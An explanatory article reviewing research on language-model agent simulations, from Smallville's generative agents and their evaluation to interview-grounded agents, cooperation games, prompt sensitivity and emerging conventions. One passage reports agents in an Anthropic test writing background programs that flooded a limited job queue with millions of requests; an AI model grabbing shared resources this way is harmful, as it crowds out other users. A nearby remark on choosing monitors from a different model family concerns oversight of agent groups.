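Agents with only a list of events were poor at drawing conclusions. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Reflection adds general statements to an agent's memories when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day.

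The software gives the language model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It retrieves memories relevant to each question, then asks the model for five insights and the memories that support each one. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software stores each insight in the memory stream with links to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who was also absorbed in research.

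### Plans, reactions and conversations

When the model chose each action separately, the actions were plausible individually but didn't make a believable day. Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. So each agent starts the day with a plan of five to eight items, which the model splits into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy Lin, a music student, planned to compose from 1 pm to 5 pm. The hour from 4 pm became a break, which the model divided into a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and tidying his workspace at 4:50. To save computation, the software works out these details only for the near future.

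Agents also have to respond to unplanned events. At each time step, the software records what an agent can see nearby and prompts the model to choose between continuing the plan and reacting. When John comes home and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the software retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including his composition project. The model suggests that John ask about the project, and the software rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

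The model writes conversations one line at a time, using the dialogue so far and a summary of the speaker's memories about the other agent. Both agents store the conversation, which allows information to spread. One morning Eddy told his father, John, about his composition. When Eddy's mother, Mei, asked John about him shortly afterwards, John told her what he had heard.

### What the evaluators preferred

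Park and colleagues tested how believable the agents were by interviewing them after two simulated days. The questions covered each agent's identity (such as its typical weekday), memory, plans, reactions to events (such as a burning breakfast), and reflections (such as what to give an acquaintance for a birthday).

The researchers recruited 100 evaluators online. Each watched a replay of one agent's life and could read its memories. Each also saw five questions with five answers to each question. One answer came from the full design and three from versions without access to some or all of the memory stream. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered as the agent. Evaluators ranked the answers from most to least believable.

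The researchers converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, which Xbox uses to rate game players. The last column below converts those ratings into the chance that an answer from the full design would rank above one from the other condition, assuming TrueSkill's standard settings.

| Source of the answers | Rating | Chance that the full design ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | – |
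| No reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

In a separate test on the raw ranks, every pair of conditions differed significantly except the bottom two. The interviews suggest why memory and reflection helped. Without memory, Abigail Chen denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. Without reflection, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang liked, despite many conversations with him. With reflection, she suggested books or software about mathematical music composition.

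The article also reports an effect size of 8.16 between the full design and the version with no memory, and describes this as eight standard deviations. That would be enormous if it meant what an effect size usually means. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is

d = (difference between two averages) / (standard deviation of individual scores).

The reported effect size is meant to show how far two groups differ compared with the variation within them. But the standard deviations used here, about 0.7 points, measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each condition's rating, not how much individual answers varied. With more evaluators, this uncertainty would shrink and the reported effect would grow even if the evaluators' preferences stayed the same, so the figure doesn't measure how much more lifelike the agents were. It also doesn't match the published ratings, which give 8.68 / 0.71, or about 12.2.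 The estimated 93% chance of ranking higher is easier to interpret. That is a large advantage, but the comparison was with an agent that couldn't remember its own acquaintances.

All the versions answered from the same two-day run of the full design. Park and colleagues think this understates the differences between versions, because agents without reflection or planning would have had different experiences over those two days. Because of the shared run, the study also tested only interview answers and left open whether the town would have functioned without reflection.

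The comparison with people is weaker still. The researchers wanted to check for basic competence, and they say the crowdworkers don't represent the best people can do. They read one answer from each crowdworker and had other workers redo four of the 25 sets because the answers were incoherent or out of character. Even so, the crowdworkers' answers were not rated significantly more believable than those of the version with no memory. Either many of the crowdworkers' answers were poor, or the evaluators gave little weight to whether an answer fitted the agent's experiences.

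Fluent writing may also have influenced the rankings. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation, warns that fluent and assertive language can lead evaluators to overestimate the quality of what they read. But the agents often sounded too formal, which could have lowered their rankings instead. The agents did better than strangers playing a part, but this doesn't show that they behaved like real residents of a town.

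### How news travelled

The second evaluation covered the whole town. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. After two days, Park and colleagues asked every agent about both.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew of the party | 1 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Agents who knew of Sam's candidacy | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
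| Pairs who knew of each other | about 50 of 300 | about 222 of 300 |

The researchers traced every agent's claim to know the news to a conversation in which the agent had heard it, so none of these claims was invented. They don't report checking the agents that said they didn't know, and some of those may have heard the news too. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when asked about the election, he replied that he hadn't been following it closely.

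In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the town with GPT-4.1-mini and found that the original interview method often omitted critical information. That method retrieved a limited set of memories and summarised them before the agent answered. Newer models can read much more text, so Choi and colleagues gave theirs up to 1,000 unsummarised memories. They read the agents' memories directly to find out who knew about the party.

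The last row of the table comes from network density, the share of possible pairs who know of each other:

density = 2E / (V × (V − 1)),

where V is the number of agents and E the number of pairs who know of each other. With 25 agents, there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, which means about 172 new pairs in two days. The researchers also checked these answers, and found that 6 of 453 (1.3%) were invented.

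Knowing of someone is weak evidence of a relationship, and the number of new pairs depends on how readily agents start talking. Each time two agents met, the original software had the model decide yes or no on whether to start a conversation. Choi and colleagues found this decision overly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they had the model give a probability instead. On the day of the party, their agents began a conversation in about half of their encounters with agents they hadn't known at the start. The rise in density shows that the agents met, talked and remembered each other, but not that people would get acquainted so quickly.

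### The party and the seven absences

On 13 February, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the café with Maria's help. That evening Maria invited Klaus, and he accepted. Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party came the next day, including Maria and Klaus. Most stayed away, though Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* says that "many" of the invited friends and acquaintances came.

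When Park and colleagues interviewed the seven absent agents, three mentioned scheduling conflicts. Rajiv, a painter, for example, said he was busy with an upcoming exhibition. The other four said they were interested, but they hadn't planned to come on the day.

People also skip parties for both reasons, so the absences don't make the simulation less believable, but they could have a technical cause. To attend, an agent had to retrieve the invitation while planning its day, include the party in the plan and then follow the plan. For the four interested agents, one of the first two steps probably failed. An agent's absence doesn't show whether it imitated a forgetful guest or the retrieval score ranked the invitation too low. The agents' explanations don't show this either, because the model wrote them afterwards from whatever memories it had retrieved.

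Memory retrieval could fail. When asked about the party, an agent named Tom Moreno said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party.

Some of the five guests might have been at the café anyway, since it was a common place for lunch and conversation. Choi and colleagues provide a rough check. They compared ordinary runs with runs in which the agents read news of a swine flu outbreak. In one outbreak run, Isabella postponed the party, but two agents still went to the café during the hours planned for it, including Klaus, who had a research discussion there. To measure the effect of the invitations, Park and colleagues would have needed to run the same town without a party.

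### Invented details and misread rules

The agents rarely invented whole experiences, but they embellished real ones. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour, an economist named Adam Smith, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. This detail came from the model's training data, which covered the 18th-century author of the same name.

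The agents also misread the rules of places. Some entered the college dormitory's bathroom while it was occupied, because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, though this one held only one. Some entered shops after closing time. As agents learned about more places, they made stranger choices, and several began having lunch at the bar, which the designers had intended for the evening. Park and colleagues suggest describing the dormitory bathroom as a "one-person bathroom". That would probably work, but designers would have to anticipate rules that a real resident would learn from one mistake.

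Some behaviour may have come from the program rather than the model. When Choi and colleagues ran their version without requiring answers in a fixed format, the model often made mistakes and the program fell back on preset actions, such as visiting the park. Someone watching the map could easily mistake these for actions the model had generated.

The agents were also too agreeable. Other residents proposed that Isabella include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event in her party, and she rarely said no, although the ideas didn't fit her character. Later she claimed to be very interested in literature. Klaus seems to have changed in a similar way. When asked what inspired him, he mentioned his research, but also local politics, the development of medicines and mathematical patterns in nature.

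Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully, made the agents too agreeable. Agreeableness is useful in an assistant but makes it harder to imitate a town, where people refuse invitations, dislike each other's ideas and keep their own interests. It probably also made the party easier to organise, because the agents readily accepted invitations and offered to help. Memory can make the problem worse, because an agent can later treat each polite agreement as evidence of what it likes.

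### What the designers supplied

Park and colleagues call the town's social behaviour emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it. This is true of the individual conversations and actions, but the designers supplied the starting point for each main event.

| Event | Supplied at the start | Produced during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The party | Isabella's intention, with the date, time and place | Invitations, decorations and the guests' decisions |
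| The date | Maria's crush on Klaus | Her invitation and his acceptance |
| The election | Sam's candidacy | The spread of the news and opinions about him |
| Acquaintances | About 50 pairs and some opinions of each other | About 172 more pairs |

Isabella may have been set up to invite people as well as to hold the party. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built a cheaper version of the system in *Affordable Generative Agents*, describe her as planning to invite as many people as possible. If that was in her instructions, her invitations are less surprising than how they spread and how the guests responded. It would also help explain why the party became better known than the election, since Isabella would have had a reason to tell everyone and worked at a counter where customers came to her.

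The biographies also shaped who met whom. Yu and colleagues ran a smaller town with only Isabella, Maria and Klaus. They point out that both students have lunch at Isabella's café by design, so she is bound to see them and invite them. Over repeated runs, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents in a fixed environment have a limited range of behaviour that closely follows their biographies. Adding random memories to the prompts widened the range. In one case, the memory that a toilet was free led Isabella to clean it before her guests arrived.

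The emergent behaviour is still an achievement. No programmer wrote a rule for asking someone to a party, and GPT-3.5 had no built-in memory between calls. Maria's invitation to Klaus depended on the software combining her crush, which was in her biography, with the party, which she had learned about during the run. However, a language model's training data includes many stories in which a character with a crush hears about a Valentine's Day party. The simulation shows that such a model can carry a familiar story through many separate conversations, but not that it can produce social behaviour absent from its training data.

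### One town, run once

Park and colleagues report the results of a single run of two simulated days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Language models choose words partly at random, and a small difference early on can change what happens later. If Isabella misses one talkative customer, the people that customer would have told may never hear about the party. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier studies, and repeats its own simulation of an online forum 30 times.

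Five of the twelve invited agents attended. Even if they had decided independently, that result would be compatible with a long-run attendance rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%. But the agents influenced each other, as when Maria brought Klaus, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

Other researchers later repeated the party with modified versions of the town.

| Version | Runs | Knew of the party | Came |
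|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with cheaper planning and memory | Several | 12 to 17 | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary runs | 3 | 13, 12 and 13 | 8, 6 and 8 |

These results make it unlikely that the original party was a fluke. The number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy varied more, from 4 to 12 in the runs by Yu and colleagues. But all these versions use the same map, much the same biographies and most of the same design, so they don't show that news would spread this far in a different town.

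It is also unclear how much the agents' reflections and detailed plans contributed to these totals. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) reproduced eight simulations, including Smallville, replacing each agent with a simple formula fitted to a language model's decisions. Itkin argues that such formulas can match a whole group's behaviour when all its agents react to the same information, but are less reliable when each agent reacts only to its neighbours. If a formula gives the same totals, those totals are weak evidence that the agents' more elaborate reasoning mattered.

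The party can also fail completely. Gao and colleagues describe a run with an open model in which Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting, but she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After the researchers trained the model on human choices, she invited people and most of the participants attended. Gao and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report how often either outcome occurred, but it shows that the architecture needs a model that makes adequate decisions at each step.

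In a single run, the Smallville simulation showed that a language model could keep 25 characters reasonably consistent for two days, spread news among them and bring several to the same place at the right time. One run is enough to show that this is possible, which was an open question before 2023. The interview study adds good evidence that agents give more believable answers when they have access to their memories, plans and reflections.

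A single run can't establish how often a party succeeds, which parts of the design its success depends on, or whether news spreads among the agents as it does among people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of 29 papers, found that eight tested how something spreads through a network, and that such tests often compare the results with human patterns. Park and colleagues measured the spread of news but had no human town to compare it with. The residents were also fictional, so nobody could check an agent's choices against those of a real counterpart. Later studies avoided this problem by modelling their agents on real people.

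## Does lifelike behaviour mean that a simulation matches real people?

A character can seem lifelike without resembling anyone in particular. Park and colleagues tested whether observers found Smallville's residents believable. Three stricter tests compare a simulation with data from people. The first checks whether an agent that imitates a particular person gives the same answers as that person. The second checks whether group-level results match, such as the share who cooperate. The third and most demanding checks whether the agents produce those results by the same process as people do.

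The process matters because researchers often want to know what would happen if something changed. Suppose about 50 of a town's 100 residents visit the café each evening, either because the same 50 always go or because every resident tosses a coin to decide. If the café bans ten of last night's customers, 40 people will come the next evening in the first case and an average of 45 in the second.

### A thousand interviews

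After Smallville, some of the same researchers built agents that imitate real people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such agents could predict individuals' answers. The researchers first published the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it in November 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

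An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each. They also took a personality test, played five economic games, took part in five experiments and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript in the model's context and had the model answer as that person.

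People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered again two weeks later. The researchers used their consistency to scale the agents' accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the agent gets right) / (share of answers the person repeats).

In the 2024 version, the agents got 68.85% of the survey answers right and the participants repeated 81.25% of theirs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this 85% is not the share of answers that the agents got right.

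The ratio also makes weak agents look good. In the revised version, agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored 0.76 (60.4 / 79.5). A more informative measure is the share of the gap between those agents and the participants' own consistency that the extra information closed.

| What the model had to go on | Survey answers right | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0% |
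| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 47% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 65% |
| Both, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 77% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An agent could score above 79.5%. Someone who answers yes to a question 80% of the time will repeat an earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but an agent that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

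The interviews made the agents more like particular people. Agents given only demographic details agreed with the person they represented 61% of the time, but they agreed with an agent that knew nothing about that person 75% of the time. For agents given interviews and surveys, these figures were 73% and 64%. In the interviews, participants directly answered only about one in ten of the survey questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work.

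Results were worse for the economic games, which come closest to social behaviour because the choices affect other people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' predictions differed from participants' choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on the information the agents were given. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and participants' own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Interviews did not make the agents more accurate, and the agents' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money.

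In the five experiments, the agents predicted well which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.92, but their effects were typically 4.9 times too large, even when the agents had interview and survey data. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who relied on such an estimate would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

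Simulating interaction differs from predicting survey answers because each reply in a conversation affects what the other person says next. If an agent got each reply right 73% of the time, independently, it would get ten in a row right only 4% of the time. Some errors might cancel out, but a test on separate answers can't show whether they do.

Researchers have since tried to predict how whole groups answer, without interviewing anyone. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system small enough to run on a laptop. On unseen questions from surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match a group's real ones. The error was 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group. The system did better than both, but their results show that predictions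 of group totals can be fairly accurate without simulating anyone.

### The right total from the wrong people

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, every player chose whether to cooperate with all its neighbours or with none. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In some versions, the neighbours changed every round.

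The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation rate was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets, in percentage points.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
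| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages differed by four to nine points, so the match was only approximate. Part of the match came from choosing the best of nine models. In three of the four versions, the agents were also much more like one another than people were.

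The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers calculated how likely players were to cooperate, given their own last move and how many neighbours had just cooperated. For players on the fixed grid who had cooperated in the previous round, the agents' probabilities typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. For those who had defected, having more cooperative neighbours shifted the agents' probabilities in the opposite direction from people's.

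Some of the human players may have chosen at random. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, the error fell from 40 points to about 26, so randomness explains only part of the mismatch. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that such a simulation might forecast a total under similar conditions, but is unreliable for predicting how people would respond to new incentives.

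*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar split over time. Its benchmark, SILICA, runs groups of agents through five kinds of experiment with published human results. In one, four players receive 20 points per round and choose how much to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People typically contribute half of their points at first and much less by the tenth round.

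| | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simple formula (contribute if others do) | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

Of the 11 models with enough runs, eight started with contributions within ten points of people's, but none finished that close. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell clearly, and they were far below people's from the start. The formula, which is older than language models, did better than any of the models. Letting players pay to punish one another raised contributions in the human experiment, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.

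All 12 models in the benchmark were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the best current models behave. The human results also come mostly from university students in Western countries, so a model that doesn't match them might still behave like people elsewhere.

### Bullet points and the order of options

If a simulated result reflects how people behave, it shouldn't depend on how the researchers formatted the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, but GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku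 4.5, but 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Not every change has such an effect. Ye and colleagues found that the layout of the game's history made little difference. In Bin Tareaf's tests, only 8 of 71 changes that kept the information the same had a significant effect, compared with 56 of 111 that changed what the agents were told. But one of the eight, swapping the order of the two possible actions in the prompt, reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Researchers can't tell in advance which details will matter for which model.

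Defenders can reply that people are also sensitive to wording and order. Ye and colleagues accept that all research methods have such weaknesses, but argue that other fields have standard ways to check for them. Neither study tested the differently formatted instructions on people, so it is unclear how much the models' sensitivity differs from that of humans. Still, it would be surprising if bullet points made most people who would otherwise cooperate defect.

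Larooij and Törnberg, in their review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, identify validation as the weak point of such simulations. They argue that language models can make simulated people more realistic but also add sources of uncertainty, such as cultural bias and sensitivity to prompts. Ye and colleagues recommend choosing checks according to how the simulation is used. A few checks are enough if researchers use it only to suggest an idea, but if they use it to recommend a policy, its findings should be consistent across several prompts, designs and models.

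*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how companies, funders and regulators respond to AI benchmarks, and presents the results as hypotheses to test. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a prominent defence of the approach, also recommends it for pilot and exploratory studies at present. Critics and defenders therefore disagree less about current uses than about how soon simulations could support stronger claims.

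### Has the model read the experiment?

A model may reproduce a famous result because its training data included a description of it. Researchers can check for this by changing the rules so that the published behaviour is no longer a good strategy. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it.

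Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was close to the human one and did not reflect the new payoff. This looks like recall, although recall should also have produced such a limit under the ordinary rules, where the model had none. Three other models had no clear limit even under the new rules. Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, had the right limit.

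Bin Tareaf found that a model's answer to whether it recognised an experiment didn't predict its behaviour, so asking isn't enough. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six conditions for valid simulations, including that agents can't work out which experiment they are in. The others are varied profiles, real interaction, memory, prompts that don't dictate the outcome, and comparison with real-world data. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to prevent recognition by calling the two choices "green" and "brown", though a model could still recognise the payoffs.

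The interview study is the best evidence that recall doesn't explain every match between simulations and real people. A model may have read the published totals of the General Social Survey, but it can't use them to work out which of two people of the same age, race and party gave a particular answer, so the improvement from interviews must come from what the participants said. This argument doesn't apply to the economic games, where interviews brought no improvement.

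### Too little variety

Language models tend to give typical answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it limits what researchers can claim.

Differences between people can decide what a group does. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have, and each needs a different number, from 0 to 99. The person who needs 0 starts, the person who needs 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If everyone instead needs the average number, about 50, nobody starts. A simulation could therefore get the average right and still predict the wrong outcome.

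The proposals in the defence are to give models more context about each person and to train them on social science data. The revised interview study supports both ideas. The standard deviation of agents' survey answers was 70% of the participants' when agents had only demographic details, and 87% when they had interviews and surveys. Agents' attitudes also correlated too strongly with political ideology. The average correlation was 0.57 for agents with demographic details and 0.38 for those with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.26 for people. Training a model on other participants' data reduced these distortions further.

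However, the trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer in the economic games. The remedy also makes simulation less appealing, since researchers have to recruit real people first. Paying participants $60 each for the interviews and first round of surveys cost about $63,000. That may still be worthwhile if other researchers can reuse the agents for many questions.

### How many samples is one town?

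Agents that talk to each other aren't independent, so a simulation with 1,000 agents doesn't provide 1,000 independent observations. If one agent persuades all the others, for example, the researcher has observed a single event.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested how much interaction changes identical copies of a model. Groups of eight copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, each copy answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire. Its scores on five traits moved by a total of about 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for copies that had the same instructions but no discussion. The difference is about 0.2 points per trait on a five-point scale.

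Other copies wrote just as much alone, and their scores moved by about 1.4 points. The difference between talking and writing alone could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that a long history changes a model's answers. It doesn't show that talking to others changes them, although the paper's title suggests this.

Nor does a change in every agent prove that the agents depend on one another. A more direct measure is ρ, the correlation between members of the same group. With n agents per group, the number of independent observations that each group is worth is about

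n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

The highest of the four estimates of ρ was 0.129, which would make eight agents equivalent to 8 / 1.9 = 4.2 independent ones. The lowest estimate was slightly below zero, so the dependence was not consistent. The dependence could be much stronger for opinions on the topic the agents discuss than for answers to an unrelated questionnaire.

Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each group as one observation, however many agents it contains. This is the safe choice, and it means that one run of Smallville, with its 25 residents, counts as a single observation. Having too few observations is also the easiest objection to answer, because researchers can rerun a simulation, unlike a real town, as often as they can afford. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, for example, contains 9,115 runs.

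### A town where wages stayed flat

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) met several of these standards. The researchers simulated a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents that could work, shop and talk, and 762 businesses based on real ones. Some agents owned a business and could set its prices and pay its wages. The software accounted for every rupee. The researchers used 91 runs, most covering two simulated weeks.

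In one comparison, they raised the number of tourists arriving per hour from 0.5 to 6.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | × 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | × 3.07 |
| Total revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | × 4.62 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | × 1.03 |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | little change |

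Revenue rose about 4.6-fold because more businesses made sales and each sold more (1.50 × 3.07 ≈ 4.6). The small changes in wages and repricing could be due to chance. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90% to 20%, so the businesses kept nearly all the extra money.

The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money. Regmi and colleagues compare the 3% to 4% that the agents spent with the 20% to 50% that real households typically spend.

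A textbook model would predict that some of the extra revenue feeds through to wages and prices. But real wages and menu prices don't change every day either, and two weeks is short compared with studies of household spending, which often cover several months. The length of the run mattered for another result. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting positions, but in the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

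The design of the town may explain much of the rest. Every item started with a price that stayed the same unless an owner changed it. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 actions. With 100 agents and 762 businesses, most businesses probably had no agent who could change their prices. The purchase tool that Regmi and colleagues describe buys food, so an agent with 5,000 extra rupees may have had little to spend them on. Attempts to start a conversation failed 97% of the time, mainly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, which may have left workers few chances to ask for a raise.

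The results also depended on the choice of model. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b reduced median wealth by 23% and changed every other measure of wealth, inequality and tool use in the comparison. The comparison did not cover whether wages respond to tourists. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six pairs of runs, the researchers could have missed one.

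So far, the flat wages are a finding only about this simulated town. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, and changing nothing else, but they didn't run this test. If wages then rose with tourism, the original result would mostly reflect the prompt.

To test whether the language models or the town's design kept wages from moving, researchers could replace the owners with a simple rule, such as raising prices after a busy day and wages when staff are short. If wages still didn't move, the town's design would be preventing it. If they did, the language models would be the cause, and putting human players in the same roles would show whether people behave any differently.

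None of these tests would show that real economies work this way. That would take records of wages and menu prices in Pokhara's busy and quiet seasons. He, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *ABSClaw* that simulations matched observed outcomes better when their people, places and social networks were based on real data. Regmi and colleagues took their map and businesses from a real place, but they didn't compare the simulated owners' decisions with those of real owners. If Pokhara's wages also stay flat when tourists arrive, the simulation will have matched the overall wage pattern. Researchers would still need to find out whether real owners considered raising wages and decided against it or, like most of the agents, hardly ever used the option.

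## How do the same choices and habits come to be shared across many agents?

Agents can behave alike without any contact, because copies of one model that receive similar instructions tend to make similar choices. Agents that interact can also adjust to one another until they settle on a convention, a choice that each follows because the others do. An agent can also imitate what it sees a peer do. These causes call for different remedies. Cutting off the agents' messages, for example, would prevent conventions and imitation, but copies of one model would still tend to make similar choices.

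### Eighteen branches with one name

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" without being given a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

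Similarity among agents can cause problems when they share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A more varied group might have done the same, since each agent has a reason to send requests more often when the others do. But similar agents are likely to start doing this at the same time, with none holding back.

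People often rely on groups for safety because they assume that the members will make different mistakes. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a ruinous purchase. If their errors are independent, one agent fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. If the agents always decide alike, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once.

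Voting also becomes less useful when agents make the same errors. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 5.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors are identical. Adding agents doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents are worth only about five independent ones, as in the simulated town.

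Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation. Anderson recommends that any model monitoring a group of agents be different from the agents' own model, ideally from another model family, so that it is less likely to fail when they do.

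### The naming game

Agents must interact to form a convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested how one forms by having groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters as a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt never told the agents that they belonged to a group, and it described every partner as the same "Player 2".

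At first, agents choose names more or less at random, so about one pair in ten matches. After a match, an agent tends to repeat the name it chose, and after a failure it tends to try its partner's. A name that gets slightly ahead by chance therefore produces more matches, which gives more agents a reason to use it. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one name by about the 15th round of pairings. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, although any two members rarely met twice.

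Some letters became the shared choice far more often than others, even though all were equally good. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, this was just because the agents started with the same preference, overwhelmingly choosing A before they had interacted with each other. But groups also developed preferences that their members did not show at the start.

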